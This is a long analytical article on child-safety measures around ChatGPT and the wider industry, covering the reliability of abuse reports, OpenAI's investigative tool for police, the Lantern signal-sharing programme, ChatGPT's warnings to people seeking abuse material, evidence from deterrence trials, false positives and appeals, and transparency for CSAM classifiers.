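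Until someone publishes the error rates, investigators should treat the label as one clue among several. They can reasonably use it to choose which of two otherwise similar reports to open first. It shouldn't outweigh signs that a suspect has access to a child, and nobody should close a case or postpone it indefinitely because of it. Mistaking a photograph for a synthetic picture may leave a child with an abuser, while the opposite mistake may waste several days of a detective's time.

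### When a report is wrong

A false report can harm an innocent person even if the police quickly see the mistake. Kashmir Hill described such a case in the *New York Times* in 2022. A father in San Francisco had photographed his young son's swollen genitals because a nurse asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone automatically copied the pictures to his Google account. Google's software flagged them, and the company closed his account and reported him.

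The father lost his email, contacts, years of family photos and his phone number, which Google also provided. The police obtained a warrant for his data, investigated him and concluded that he had committed no crime. The investigator had trouble telling him this because the father's phone number and email address no longer worked. Google still refused to restore the account after the father appealed with the police's findings.

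Google said its staff review such pictures, so human review did not prevent this mistake. A reviewer sees a child's body and may not know about the nurse's request. When a picture could be a medical or family photo, a company should look at the surrounding evidence before it decides, including whether the user shared the picture.

A wrongly reported person has few legal remedies in the United States. Section 2258A does not require anyone to tell users about a report and provides no procedure for withdrawing one. It also limits who a company may share the reported information with, so the company may refuse to explain the report. If prosecutors charge the person, the police may share the report with the defence. The section provides no such access for a person who is never charged, although innocent people are the most likely to be in that position.

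Suing the company is difficult too. Section 2258B protects companies from most claims over their reports, with exceptions including intentional misconduct and actual malice. A reviewer's honest mistake would normally be covered. Congress has good reason to protect reporting, since companies that feared a lawsuit over every error might stop looking for CSAM. But an innocent user then depends mainly on the company's appeals process. In the EU, the Digital Services Act generally entitles users to a statement of reasons when a hosting service closes their account, and to a complaints procedure on larger public platforms.

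Companies can do more than the law requires. They can suspend an account during an investigation without deleting its contents, and restore it if the police find no crime. In the US they already have to preserve the reported material for a year, so much of what the user lost may still exist. They can also send NCMEC a correction as soon as they discover a mistake, which might reach the police before an officer applies for a warrant.

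## Tools for police investigators and signals shared between companies

Investigators can use a subpoena, court order or warrant to obtain account records, login histories and messages from companies. US investigators call this material legal process returns. Police also seize phones and hard drives. In OpenAI's *Using AI to Protect Children Online* (2026), a recorded public conversation, Thorn's chief executive Julie Cordua says these can hold terabytes of data, and that people would need years to look at every file. The police first need to know whether someone is harming a child now, and how to reach that child.

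### What OpenAI offers the police

OpenAI offers training, plugins (add-ons to existing software) and investigative tools to child-safety units. Newsroom America reports that the first tool helps investigators review chat logs and legal process returns by suggesting possible connections, building timelines and linking its findings to the source material.

Access depends on "agency authorization and program requirements", which Newsroom America does not explain. Presumably a detective needs the force's approval to sign up. Most CyberTipline reports concern users outside the United States, so it matters whether police forces there qualify. A force would also need to know where the tool stores the logs, because the logs contain victims' private messages and local law may restrict sending those to an outside company.

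Some returns will come from OpenAI itself. Its policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2025) is to disclose user data only in response to valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 620 government requests for non-content data, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests. That is about one request for every 160 reports it sent to NCMEC in the same period, and the requests cover every kind of crime. A report may already contain what the police need, so the ratio doesn't show that they ignored the other reports. But investigators will probably use the tool mostly on other companies' records.

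### One case through the tool

The man in the last section uploaded pictures of a child to a photo-editing app and wrote that the child would be staying with him at the weekend. Suppose the police identify him on Wednesday and get warrants for his accounts on a messaging service and a gaming platform. The companies hand over 24,000 messages and several years of login records. Reading the messages at five seconds each would take more than 33 hours.

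The investigator loads the returns and the app's report into the tool. It puts the uploads, logins and messages on one timeline, so she doesn't have to convert three companies' time zones by hand. It picks out 40 messages about the weekend, one of which names the child's mother. It also suggests that a second gaming account belongs to the man, because somebody logged in to it from his home IP address on four of the six evenings when he used the app. Within an hour or so, she has opened the message about the mother, read the conversation around it and has a name to look up.

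Such a tool should help most in a case like this, because the investigator needs one fact quickly and can check it herself once she knows where it is. The tool can also go wrong here in several ways.

In March the man wrote to a friend, "Same plan with my cousin's little one." The message contains no name, age or date, and the tool does not select it. It may concern a second child, whom the investigator won't learn about if she reads only the messages the tool selected.

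**A false connection.** The second gaming account belongs to the man's lodger, who uses the same Wi-Fi. The login records are genuine and the IP addresses match, but the conclusion is wrong. If the police act on it, they may seize an innocent person's phone.

The tool's summary wrongly states that the man admitted meeting the child alone at a swimming pool, when in the original he was repeating the mother's accusation in order to deny it. If the investigator copies the summary into an application for another warrant without checking it, a judge may rely on a confession the man never made.

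The link to the source material is a good way to catch the last mistake, if she opens it. It would also expose a message that the tool had invented or attributed to the wrong person. It helps less with the lodger, because the linked records are accurate and she has to think of another explanation for them. It doesn't help with the missed message, because there is no finding to attach a link to.

She can reduce that last risk by searching the logs with her own terms and reading complete conversations from the most important days. She should also record which parts nobody has read. After the weekend, when the child is safe, someone can read the rest more slowly. I would be much more comfortable with her using the tool to decide what to read first than to justify leaving 23,960 messages unread.

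### What the police and the defence know about it

No police force appears to have published figures on the tool's accuracy or the time it saves, which is unsurprising less than three weeks after its release. The nearest evidence concerns Thorn Detect, a different tool that sorts the files on seized devices. Thorn's Cordua says it gets investigators to the most important information faster. That is the supplier's own account, and finding abuse images on a hard drive is a different task from interpreting a conversation. Cordua also says AI can group and prioritize material so that people see less of it, but that it won't solve cases.

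A police unit could test OpenAI's tool by running it on a closed case, where its detectives already know which messages are important, and counting how many of those the tool finds.

Missed messages can also hurt the defence. US prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused, including evidence that only the police know about. Suppose one of the 24,000 messages shows that the man's brother had borrowed his phone on two of the evenings. If the tool doesn't flag it and no detective notices it, the prosecutor won't know to point it out. Giving the defence the complete returns helps, but a public defender may have even less time to read them than the police do.

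Few rules require police to disclose their use of AI. Utah and California passed laws in 2025 that require officers to disclose when they used generative AI to write a police report. These laws may not cover a detective who used AI only to find messages and then wrote the report herself. No general US rule seems to require police to tell the defence when software selected the evidence officers read. Without that information, a defence lawyer has little reason to ask what the software left out.

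### How Lantern works

OpenAI's tool can search only the records that the police already have. An offender may meet a child in a game, move the conversation to a messaging app and send money through a payment service. Each company then holds only part of the evidence, which may not be enough for it to recognize the abuse.

Lantern, which the Tech Coalition launched in 2023, lets companies share signals, which are pieces of information that may help another company find abuse on its own service. A signal can be a web address, the hash of a file, a keyword, a prompt for an AI model or information about an account. According to BSR, a consultancy that assessed the programme's effect on human rights, account information can include a person's name, date of birth, gender and contact details.

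Suppose OpenAI bans a user who repeatedly asked ChatGPT for abuse material, reports him to NCMEC and shares his email address through Lantern. A gaming company finds an account with the same address. Its investigators read the account's messages, see that he has been asking children for pictures, and ban and report him too. If he had used a different address for the game, the signal would not have matched his account. For this reason, the Tech Coalition wants companies to share several details about each offender.

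Technology companies and financial institutions can apply to join Lantern. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, an applicant needs staff who can investigate signals manually and a privacy policy that tells users how it shares their data, and it must sign a legal agreement with the other members. The Tech Coalition says financial institutions can receive signals but not send them. The police are not members, and they learn of a case when a company reports it or answers their legal demands.

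A company must manually review a signal before uploading it to Lantern. The signal must concern a violation of the company's rules against child sexual exploitation, and sharing it must be lawful, necessary and proportionate. The company also adds at least one standard tag, and can include the number of its CyberTipline report so that others know NCMEC already has the case. Lantern does not support automatic bans, and a company that receives a signal must review it itself and may act only if it finds a violation of its own rules.

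Signals from Twitch led Meta to the Facebook account of a man who appeared to be exploiting several boys. He seemed to be the head coach of a children's football academy in Britain, and he also ran an Instagram account in which he posed as a teenage girl. The police later confirmed his arrest. In another case, Meta's signals helped Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, find 18 accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases of CSAM. The Tech Coalition says Block would have had difficulty recognizing the payments without Meta's information. The Tech Coalition chose successful cases for its report, but they show how one company's evidence can help another understand its own.

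### What the 2025 figures show

At the end of 2025, Lantern had 31 members, 28 of them technology companies and three financial institutions. They shared 983,602 signals during the year.

| Type of signal | Number in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 574,702 | 58% |
| Hashes | 369,230 | 38% |
| Keywords and AI prompts | 32,729 | 3% |
| Account information | 6,941 | 0.7% |

Fewer than one signal in 100 concerned an account directly, although the main reason for the programme is that offenders move between services. The Tech Coalition acknowledges that account signals fell from the year before and wants to reverse the decline.

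Members reported acting against 31,504 accounts in 2025 (another page of the same report has 31,485), 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content. These actions were in addition to any the company that sent the signal had already taken. The figures are minimums because reporting is voluntary and only 26 companies took part.

Lantern has contributed to action against 164,575 accounts since its launch, 133,071 of them in 2023 and 2024. The figure for 2025 is less than half the average of those two years, even though nearly half of all signals date from 2025. This doesn't necessarily mean that Lantern is getting worse, because companies have changed how they record outcomes and a single investigation can dominate a year. In the pilot phase, for example, web addresses from the file-storage company MEGA led Meta to remove more than 10,000 accounts and pages, according to Tech Coalition's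 *Announcing Lantern*. Either way, the number of signals is a poor measure of what the programme achieves.

Part of the difficulty is that a company can hardly check half a million web addresses by hand, and few members have automated the work. Only five connected their own systems to Lantern's database in 2025, while 22 used its web interface and four had not finished setting up access. Three more companies got the automatic connection working for the first time at the Tech Coalition's 2026 event for engineers.

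Participation is uneven too. Fifteen companies shared signals in 2025, up from eight, so about half of the members contributed none.

### What OpenAI adds

Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has begun participating in Lantern but doesn't specify which signals it sends. OpenAI could help most with AI-related abuse, where Lantern members have shared a narrow range of signals. They shared 5,641 AI-related signals in 2025, up from 327 in 2024. All of them were web addresses from social media companies, and the most common kind linked to "nudify" services. Such links help app stores and advertising companies find the services but don't identify their users.

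OpenAI sees what people ask an AI system to do, sometimes before they approach a child or share an image anywhere else. If it had shared account information for one in 20 of its NCMEC reports from the first half of 2026, and each of those reports concerned a different user, it would have contributed about 6,300 signals. Lantern's members shared a total of 6,941 in all of 2025. OpenAI would first need enough staff to review each signal, and many would match nothing on other companies' platforms.

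OpenAI can also receive signals. If a messaging company has banned someone for grooming, OpenAI's investigators could check whether the same person has used ChatGPT to write messages to children. One such conversation may look harmless without the other company's information.

The Tech Coalition planned a working group in 2026 for members that offer AI services, to determine which signals are useful. Members will have to be careful with prompts, because another company can judge very little from a prompt without the rest of the conversation.

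### When a mistaken signal spreads

If a company wrongly closes a person's account and shares that decision, the person may lose accounts with other companies too. BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment*, which the Tech Coalition commissioned in 2023 before the launch, warns that the harm may compound when several companies act on the same signals. BSR adds that companies may penalize users without notice for something they did on another service. It also expects that unsubstantiated signals could do more harm to some groups, such as LGBTQ people, sex workers and speakers of languages that moderation tools handle badly.

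The Tech Coalition's main reply is that no company may act on a signal alone; each must first investigate and find a violation on its own service. The coalition also vets applicants, requires annual training and limits how long signals stay in the database. In response to BSR's assessment, it said it had implemented nine of the 19 recommendations and was pursuing or investigating the other ten.

Separate reviews protect users when a signal is wrong. If a company mistypes an email address, the others will look at a stranger's account, find nothing and leave it alone. The stranger still loses some privacy, because investigators went through the account.

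The protection is weaker when the first company misjudged a real picture. Suppose a father photographs his son's rash for a doctor, as in the Google case, and his phone copies the picture to two storage services. The first service mistakes it for abuse and shares the hash and his email address. The second finds the same picture, and its reviewer already knows that another company considered it CSAM. Both reviews rest on the same photo, and the first decision may well influence the second. A company could reduce this risk by having someone judge the picture before seeing the signal.

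Correcting the mistake may also be difficult. Only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it. Members removed 44,210 signals in 2025, including 453 with account information, but the total combines routine expiry with other removals, so it doesn't show how many signals were errors. The Tech Coalition also doesn't publish how many accounts companies restored after acting on a signal. If the father doesn't know that Lantern played a part, which is possible, he would have to appeal to each company separately without knowing what connects their decisions.

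The consequences can be more serious when banks take part, since losing a bank account can make it hard to receive wages or pay rent. The Tech Coalition had BSR review the programme's expansion into finance, and BSR recommended strictly enforcing the existing rules and carefully vetting new members.

Signals can also be about offenders who are children. BSR found that AI-generated CSAM makes it more likely that the offender is a minor. In 2025 the Tech Coalition introduced a procedure for such cases. Companies have to take extra care to verify that sharing is justified, they tag the data as sensitive, and the Tech Coalition helps them limit the signal to the company directly involved. This seems right to me, and OpenAI will probably need the procedure more often than most members. A 14-year-old who does something cruel with an image generator may need a firm response from the school and the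 police, but a gaming company and a payment service usually have no reason to know about it.

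## How ChatGPT warns people who seek abuse material

ChatGPT's new warnings are for people who ask for abuse material, perhaps for the first time, and might still be persuaded to stop. Lantern applies at a later stage, helping companies act on people whom at least one of them has already caught.

### What the user sees

If OpenAI's systems recognize that someone is asking ChatGPT where to find sexual pictures of children, a warning interrupts the conversation. According to Newsroom America, it explains the consequences and directs the user to help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses the user's access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, though the user can still reach specialist support. If the user tries again, OpenAI may restrict access for longer, and it may eventually close the account or report the user to the authorities.

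Newsroom America doesn't mention how many attempts lead to closure or whether warnings expire. It also doesn't name the support services, which matters because a British helpline would be of little use to someone in Brazil who wants to stop.

Two organizations and two researchers advised OpenAI on the warnings. Protect Children is a Finnish nonprofit that runs an online self-help programme for people who view CSAM. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity, works with people who have abused children or fear they might, and runs a confidential service called Stop It Now. Caoilte Ó Ciardha studies the psychology of sexual offending at the University of Kent. Joel Scanlan, of the University of Tasmania, independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages. That trial was most likely the one on Pornhub described below, since no results from a trial in ChatGPT appear to be public.

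### Who gets a ban instead of a warning

In September 2025, OpenAI said it banned and reported everyone who uploaded or requested CSAM, and it described no intermediate step. It also banned people who tried to get the model to write sexual stories about minors, but reported them only when apparent CSAM was involved.

Newsroom America describes the new warnings as a response to attempts to find abuse material. If OpenAI uses them only for that, its rules probably now work like this:

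| What the user does | OpenAI's rule in September 2025 | Most likely response now |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads CSAM | Immediate ban and report | The same |
| Asks ChatGPT to create CSAM | Immediate ban and report | Probably the same |
| Asks for sexual fiction about minors | Ban, and a report if apparent CSAM is involved | Unclear |
| Asks where to find CSAM | Ban and report, if OpenAI counted this as a request | Warning and 24-hour pause |

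OpenAI's response to uploads is the most certain, because a company that confirms that an image is illegal must by law report it, and a warning can't replace the report. A user who only asks where to find such images hasn't given OpenAI one, so the company probably has more freedom in how it responds.

OpenAI may find it hard to tell whether a user is trying to find abuse material or create it, because ChatGPT can both search the web and generate images, and "show me" could refer to either. If OpenAI treats an ambiguous request as a search, someone who wanted to make abuse images gets a one-day pause, but if it treats the request as an attempt to create CSAM, someone who might have responded to a warning gets a ban and a report to NCMEC.

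### Why a warning might stop someone

The theory behind the warnings comes from situational crime prevention, a branch of criminology that studies how the immediate setting affects whether people commit a crime. Some people have looked for CSAM for years and will go to great trouble to get it. Others drift toward it from legal pornography, act on an impulse, or tell themselves that typing a few words hurts nobody. A warning is much more likely to affect the second group than the first.

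The man in the example may have felt anonymous, but now he knows that the company noticed him. He can no longer tell himself that his question was a grey area. The interruption and the day-long pause also give him time to think. Criminologists have generally found that a higher chance of getting caught deters people more than a harsher punishment does. A mild response to nearly every attempt could therefore deter more people than rare prosecutions, provided OpenAI detects most attempts.

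Some people also want to stop but fear that asking for help will lead to their arrest. They may not know that confidential services exist. There is some evidence that treatment helps them. Lätth and colleagues (2022) recruited CSAM users on the dark web and randomly assigned them to an anonymous online therapy programme called Prevent It or to a placebo. The therapy group reported a larger fall in time spent viewing abuse material. However, the viewing times were self-reported, and everyone in the trial had agreed to take part in a programme, which most people who see a warning will not do.

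### The trial on Pornhub

The best-known evidence comes from Pornhub's British site. From March 2022 to August 2023, visitors who searched for a banned term saw a warning and a chatbot called reThink, which told them that their behaviour was illegal and directed them to Stop It Now. The Internet Watch Foundation says that Aylo, Pornhub's owner, constantly updates its list of more than 28,000 banned terms in several languages.

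*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) assessed the trial using data from Aylo, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation and the IWF. Searches for abuse material fell during the trial. Scanlan's presentation *reThink Chatbot* reported that most sessions included only one such search, and that in most sessions users stopped after they saw a warning. Some users kept searching.

Far fewer people went on to seek help:

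| Step | Number | Per million displays |
|---|---|---|
| Pornhub displayed the chatbot | 2.8 million | |
| Users asked for details of the support services | 1,656 | 591 |
| Users visited Stop It Now after a warning | 490 | 175 |
| Callers whom the evaluation linked to the chatbot | 68 | 24 |

These rates understate the share of people who sought help, because one person could see the chatbot many times. If each user saw it ten times on average, 280,000 people saw it, and about one in 570 visited Stop It Now. Some may also have called the helpline weeks later without mentioning Pornhub. Still, very few of the people who saw the chatbot contacted the service through it. The 490 visits may have been well worth the cost, since one person who stops offending can spare a child serious harm. But the trial's main effect, if it had one, must have been on people who just stopped searching.

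The evidence for that effect is weaker because the trial had no randomly chosen control group. Some people who searched once and left would have done so without a warning. Aylo had also banned the terms, so a search presumably found nothing with or without a warning, and users may have left because there was nothing to watch. Constant updates to the list make monthly search counts harder to compare. The fall happened over 18 months, and many other things could have changed in that time, including how many people used the site and what they had heard about its policies.

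WIRED's *A Pornhub Chatbot Stopped Millions From Searching for Child Abuse Videos* overstates the result. The article counts 4,400,960 warnings, but one person could trigger dozens, and a warning doesn't prove that the person stopped searching. The chatbot was displayed only 2.8 million times, so the two figures must measure different things. Scanlan told WIRED that searches had fallen significantly and that the messages "do work". About one search in 100 triggered a warning, a volume that Scanlan called "quite scary high".

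The Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *Chatbots and warning messages* describes the trial as a collaboration between Aylo and the two charities. All three had reasons to hope it would succeed. The university researchers who evaluated the trial had to rely on the partners' data, although it's hard to see how anyone could have studied Pornhub's searches without Aylo's help.

### Trials on decoy websites

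Randomized trials can separate a warning's effect from other changes over time. Researchers can't offer people real CSAM, so Jeremy Prichard and colleagues used decoy websites. When someone tried to visit one, the researchers either showed a warning first or let the person go straight to the landing page. They measured how many people tried to enter the site.

Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, studied 419 people looking for "barely legal" pornography, a genre about people who have supposedly just turned 18. One group saw no warning. The other four each saw a different message, about harm to viewers, harm to victims, the ability of the police to trace visitors, or the possibility that the material was illegal. The warnings put people off, and the messages about the police and the law worked best. But the groups averaged only 84 people.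 If half the people in a group that size entered the site, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way, so the trial is better evidence that warnings work than that one wording works better than another.

*Warning Messages to Prevent Illegal Sharing of Sexual Images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of warnings on men who tried to visit a fake site with free pornography. The site, called Swap My Babe, was meant to attract men willing to share sexual images. According to CrimeSolutions, a US government site that rates crime-prevention programmes, 43 percent of the men who saw a warning clicked "enter", compared with 60 percent of those who saw none. The warnings therefore turned away about 17 of every 100 men. Another 40 would have left anyway, and 43 still went in.

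CrimeSolutions gives such warnings its top rating, "Effective", based on more than one study. The rating is fair for what the trials measured, which was whether people clicked a button on a decoy site. The researchers couldn't tell whether people who left then found similar material elsewhere.

It is also uncertain how well these results apply to people who want CSAM. The researchers used "barely legal" pornography as a stand-in because earlier research suggested that it can lead people to abuse material. Someone with a passing interest in this pornography may be easier to deter than someone set on finding CSAM. But a person looking for CSAM has much more to fear from the police, so a warning could affect them more strongly. Prichard, Wortley and their colleague Paul Watters worked on both decoy trials and the Pornhub evaluation, so a trial by an unconnected team would be especially useful.

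### From a search box to a chatbot

No published trial appears to have tested these warnings in a general-purpose chatbot. ChatGPT differs from Pornhub in ways that could make a warning more or less effective.

A visitor to Pornhub can search without logging in and try another term immediately. Many ChatGPT users have an account linked to their email address, and some pay by card, so they have better reason to believe that the company knows who they are. The pause also leaves someone who relies on ChatGPT for work without it for the next day, and he risks losing his account if he tries again.

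On the other hand, people who seek abuse material through ChatGPT may be more determined than those who use a search engine. Typing a search term takes a second, but OpenAI has seen people use long role-plays to try to coax its model. Someone who has spent half an hour on that has already had several chances to reconsider. OpenAI can presumably recognize some of these people from their behaviour and ban them instead of warning them.

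The decoy trials also compared a warning with unrestricted access to the site. ChatGPT is supposed to refuse requests for abuse material, so the useful comparison is between a refusal alone and a refusal with a warning and a pause. If a refusal alone makes many people stop, the warning may add less than the 17 percentage points in the Swap My Babe trial. The pause might add more, but none of these trials tested one.

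The largest uncertainty is where people go after ChatGPT warns them. Suppose repeat attempts in ChatGPT fall from 1,000 a month to 600. The drop of 400 could be entirely due to people who stopped, or 300 could be due to people who switched to another chatbot and only 100 to people who stopped. OpenAI's figures would be the same in both cases.

Criminologists call such a switch displacement. Guerette and Bowers reviewed evaluations of measures against other crimes in 2009 and found that displacement usually didn't occur. For example, a burglar who finds better locks on one street doesn't always move to the next. But switching is easier online, where people can reach another AI service in seconds or run some models on their own computers, where no company sees the requests. A man who switches to a model on his own computer has already seen the offer of help and may remember it. But his new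 model may refuse less, and nobody will report him to NCMEC if he starts making abuse images.

Even if some users move to other services, warnings could be worthwhile if they stop impulsive users. Switching takes a little effort and a deliberate decision, which someone acting on impulse may not make. Switching also achieves less as more services show similar warnings, which is a good reason for OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* to recommend them to other developers too.

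### Tipping off offenders

An offender who gets a warning learns that OpenAI has noticed him. If he has abuse images on his laptop, he may delete them before the police search it.

A ban would alert him just as clearly as a warning, so this is a weak argument for going back to immediate bans, but a stronger one for considering when to report him. If OpenAI sees signs that a man has access to a particular child, it could send an urgent report before it shows him anything, to give the police a chance to act first. The delay would have to be short, because he shouldn't be able to keep using ChatGPT in the meantime. Newsroom America doesn't mention whether OpenAI has such a procedure.

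Most people who ask where to find CSAM give no such sign. OpenAI can either warn them immediately or file a report containing only one sentence and an email address. NCMEC receives roughly 58,000 reports every day, and police might never investigate this one. The user would then have lost an account without anyone offering help.

### A lighter response to the first attempt

It may seem wrong that someone can ask for pictures of child abuse and use ChatGPT again the next evening. A critic could add that the first attempt OpenAI detects may not be the person's first, since they may have offended for years on other services.

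Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI warns 1,000 people for the first time and 20 of them are abusing a child. Under the September 2025 rule, OpenAI would have sent NCMEC 1,000 reports. If police had followed up one in ten at random, they would have reached two of the 20. Under the new approach, police would reach none of the 20 through OpenAI's reports unless the abusers try again or OpenAI finds other evidence. But the warnings might persuade 150 of the other 980 people to stop looking for abuse images.

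There is no neutral way to weigh two children against the harm that 150 people would have done by viewing and sharing images. But OpenAI can reduce the conflict by looking for other evidence before it decides only to warn someone. An earlier hash match, a signal from another company or a remark about a particular child would each justify a report the first time. Warning people without checking anything beyond the single request would be much harder to defend.

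The lighter response also limits the harm from mistakes. Software that detects these attempts will sometimes flag innocent people, and a day's pause harms them far less than a ban and a report to NCMEC would.

### People who get the warning by mistake

Some people who are not seeking abuse material use words that also appear in requests for it. A survivor may describe what happened to her, a therapist may ask how to respond to a client who is attracted to children, a researcher may ask how offenders find each other, and a novelist may write about a family that discovers abuse.

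Far more people probably discuss child abuse with ChatGPT for good reasons than look for abuse material there. Suppose that 5,000 of every 1,000,000 conversations on the subject are attempts to find abuse material. If OpenAI's detection catches 95 percent of those attempts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other conversations, ChatGPT gives 4,750 correct warnings and 9,950 mistaken ones. About two thirds of the warnings then go to people who did nothing wrong. The real error rates may be much lower than these invented ones, but outsiders can't know unless OpenAI publishes them.

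Escalating restrictions make this worse for people whose work concerns abuse. If a therapist has ten conversations about abuse a week, each with a 1 percent chance of a false flag, the chance that she gets at least two flags in a year is about 97 percent. She would look like a repeat offender to OpenAI, although she has done the same innocent thing every week. OpenAI should therefore have a person read both conversations and consider whether the same mistake happened twice before it lengthens a restriction.

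Complaints made before the warnings began suggest how errors could arise. In *False-Positive Deactivation & Instant Appeal Auto-Rejection Bug*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, an Australian author reports losing an account under the CSAM policy for writing erotic fiction whose characters were all at least 22. In *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, a user who had built a moderation bot suspects that OpenAI's filter flagged the bot's instructions to delete sexual content involving children. In *Manual Review Request*, a user in South Korea describes losing an account in July 2026 while studying, mainly medicine, for a national licensing exam.

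Nobody outside OpenAI can check these stories, and a person who had broken the rules would have reason to tell a similar one. The stories also don't show how often mistakes happen. But each describes a plausible way for software to mistake the subject of a message for the user's intention. The owner of the moderation bot also says that OpenAI's email mentioned an earlier warning that the owner never found. A warning inside ChatGPT should at least reduce that problem, since users see it while they still remember what they wrote.

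Careful wording could limit the harm. A survivor who reads "You tried to find child abuse images" is being accused of the crime someone committed against her. OpenAI could say that the conversation appears to involve a search for such material, and offer separate links for people worried about their own behaviour and for people who have experienced abuse. This softer wording might deter offenders a little less. It should still state that looking for CSAM is illegal, because messages about the law worked best in Prichard and colleagues' trial involving "barely legal" pornography.

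### Appeals and deleted conversations

OpenAI lets users appeal warnings, temporary suspensions and closures. To appeal a suspension, they use a link in the email about it. Someone who receives separate notices about a suspension and another action, such as a warning, needs the link for the decision they want reviewed, and may have to appeal twice. People who can't open the email about a warning or a closure can use a form. OpenAI doesn't promise to restore a closed account. It does say that discussing a sensitive topic "does not, by itself" lead to permanent closure.

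OpenAI's help page gives no deadline for deciding appeals. A 24-hour pause may well end before anyone reads the appeal, and many people will be too embarrassed to send one. Appealing is still worthwhile because an uncorrected warning could lead to a longer restriction after the next mistake.

Removing the conversation makes a warning or closure harder to appeal. OpenAI asks people who appeal to explain why they think it was an error, but a novelist whose chat has disappeared has to recall the sentence that may have caused the flag. OpenAI could solve this by showing the user the flagged passage in the appeal form, unless it contains illegal material.

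"Removed" may mean only that the user can no longer see the conversation. OpenAI doesn't explain on the help page whether it keeps a copy, or for how long. If the company reports the user to NCMEC, US law requires it to preserve the report's contents for a year. The law doesn't require this for a first warning without a report, but OpenAI has to keep at least a record of the warning to recognize a second attempt.

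If the man in the example is arrested two years from now for abusing his niece, the saved text of what he asked ChatGPT that night may help to show his intentions. A saved conversation could also clear a therapist whom OpenAI flagged by mistake. But keeping every flagged conversation indefinitely would mean storing survivors' accounts of their own abuse. OpenAI could keep each conversation in restricted storage until the time for an appeal has passed, then delete those it has found to be innocent.

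## How outsiders could check whether the tools work

Outsiders can't measure how often ChatGPT warns the wrong people, because OpenAI holds the conversations. Testing an image classifier is even harder, because almost no one can legally possess the pictures required for a test.

### Why makers published so little

To test a CSAM classifier, a researcher needs thousands of abuse images, but only a few bodies, including NCMEC, the IWF and the British government, may lawfully hold large collections. Access to such a collection is valuable enough that Resolver, which offers a classifier trained on the British government's database, advertises direct access to that data as one of its two main advantages.

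Customers have had little power to demand evidence because they have had few classifiers to choose from. There are fewer than five commercial classifiers for novel CSAM, according to an April 2026 article in Tech Policy Press by Camille François, Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues. Thorn and Google supply the vast majority of the outside classifiers that platforms disclose using. In most of the AI market, by contrast, developers can choose among hundreds of models and ignore the undocumented ones.

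The first company to publish its failures also takes a risk that its competitors avoid. Journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers can now quote OpenAI's 61.3 percent detection rate for images tagged as Black, but they have no matching figure for Thorn or Google. Rodriguez and colleagues say fear of criticism and liability is a major obstacle to openness. François and her coauthors call the problem a "tragedy of first movers", in which every company waits for another to publish and none does.

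### The case for model cards

Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, and much of the AI industry has since adopted them. The argument in Tech Policy Press for extending them to child safety is mainly practical. If a platform knows its classifier does badly on one kind of image, it can send more of those images to human reviewers. Otherwise it may set the wrong threshold, assign its reviewers badly or give up on the tool. According to the article, a lack of technical evidence has already halted some child-safety programmes in the EU.

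Without a card, a buyer may not know what kind of classifier it is getting. Some makers train on confirmed abuse images, as OpenAI did. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator to avoid needing illegal training data. The combined method can miss abuse that doesn't trigger both models, and it has every weakness of the age estimator.

Offenders could read the cards too. François and her coauthors reply with a principle from computer security, that attackers find weaknesses anyway and a platform should have several defences so that one failure doesn't let an attacker through. This is convincing for overall figures, such as recall by age group, which give an offender little practical help, but less so for detailed examples of what a classifier misses. Software companies usually try to repair a security hole before they describe it in public, and retraining a classifier may take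 months. Makers could publish the overall figures and share the examples only with vetted platforms.

When OpenAI published its card in November, Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it "does advance child safety". They argue that transparency has already reduced racial bias in other kinds of image recognition. In the best-known case, researchers published the error rates of named companies' face-analysis products in 2018, and the companies then reduced their errors on darker-skinned women. But outsiders ran those tests on lawful photos and could repeat them. OpenAI chose and ran the test of its own classifier, and will presumably report on its own improvement. If a later card gives 80 percent for images tagged as Black, readers will need to know whether OpenAI used the same images and false-positive rate.

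Some of the people who praise the card have ties to OpenAI through ROOST, whose review software connects to the classifier. François is ROOST's founding president, and Vinay Rao, another author of the April article, is its chief technology officer. A partner's post on ROOST's blog lists OpenAI among the nonprofit's founders, along with Google, Roblox and Discord. François and Rao argued for model cards months before OpenAI published one, so they didn't take that position because of the launch. Their ties to OpenAI are still a reason to give their praise less weight than a stranger's and their criticism of the racial gap more.

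### A shared test on hidden images

François and her coauthors propose a closed evaluation server. A body such as NCMEC or the IWF would keep a set of verified images that no developer could see. Developers would submit their classifiers, and the body would run them on the images and return results by type of content, demographic group and origin. No additional organization would have to possess CSAM. OpenAI's model card also calls for shared, independent benchmarking, according to ROOST.

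OpenAI's classifier runs on OpenAI's own computers, and the company tells users never to send it known CSAM. For a test, OpenAI would have to install a copy at the testing body or make an exception to that rule. Choosing the images is a harder problem, because the bodies that could run the test have also supplied training data. OpenAI trained on data from NCMEC, so a test drawn from the same collection might favour its classifier over Resolver's, while a test on British images might favour Resolver's. A fairer test would use images from several countries that analysts confirmed only after the makers had finished training.

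The body should also compare the classifiers at the same false-positive rate, so the test set must include innocent images, some of them difficult ones such as bath photos. If a classifier's true recall is about 85 percent, the body needs roughly 550 abuse images to measure it to within three percentage points. Measuring recall that precisely for each of five age groups would take about 2,700 abuse images, and more if many came from the same series.

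Benchmarks already exist for easier problems. The Tech Coalition funded *PHVSpec*, which compares perceptual hashing systems for video. Researchers can make this comparison with harmless videos, because they only need to know whether an altered copy still matches its original. A classifier has to recognize abuse, so harmless videos can only show how often it raises false alarms.

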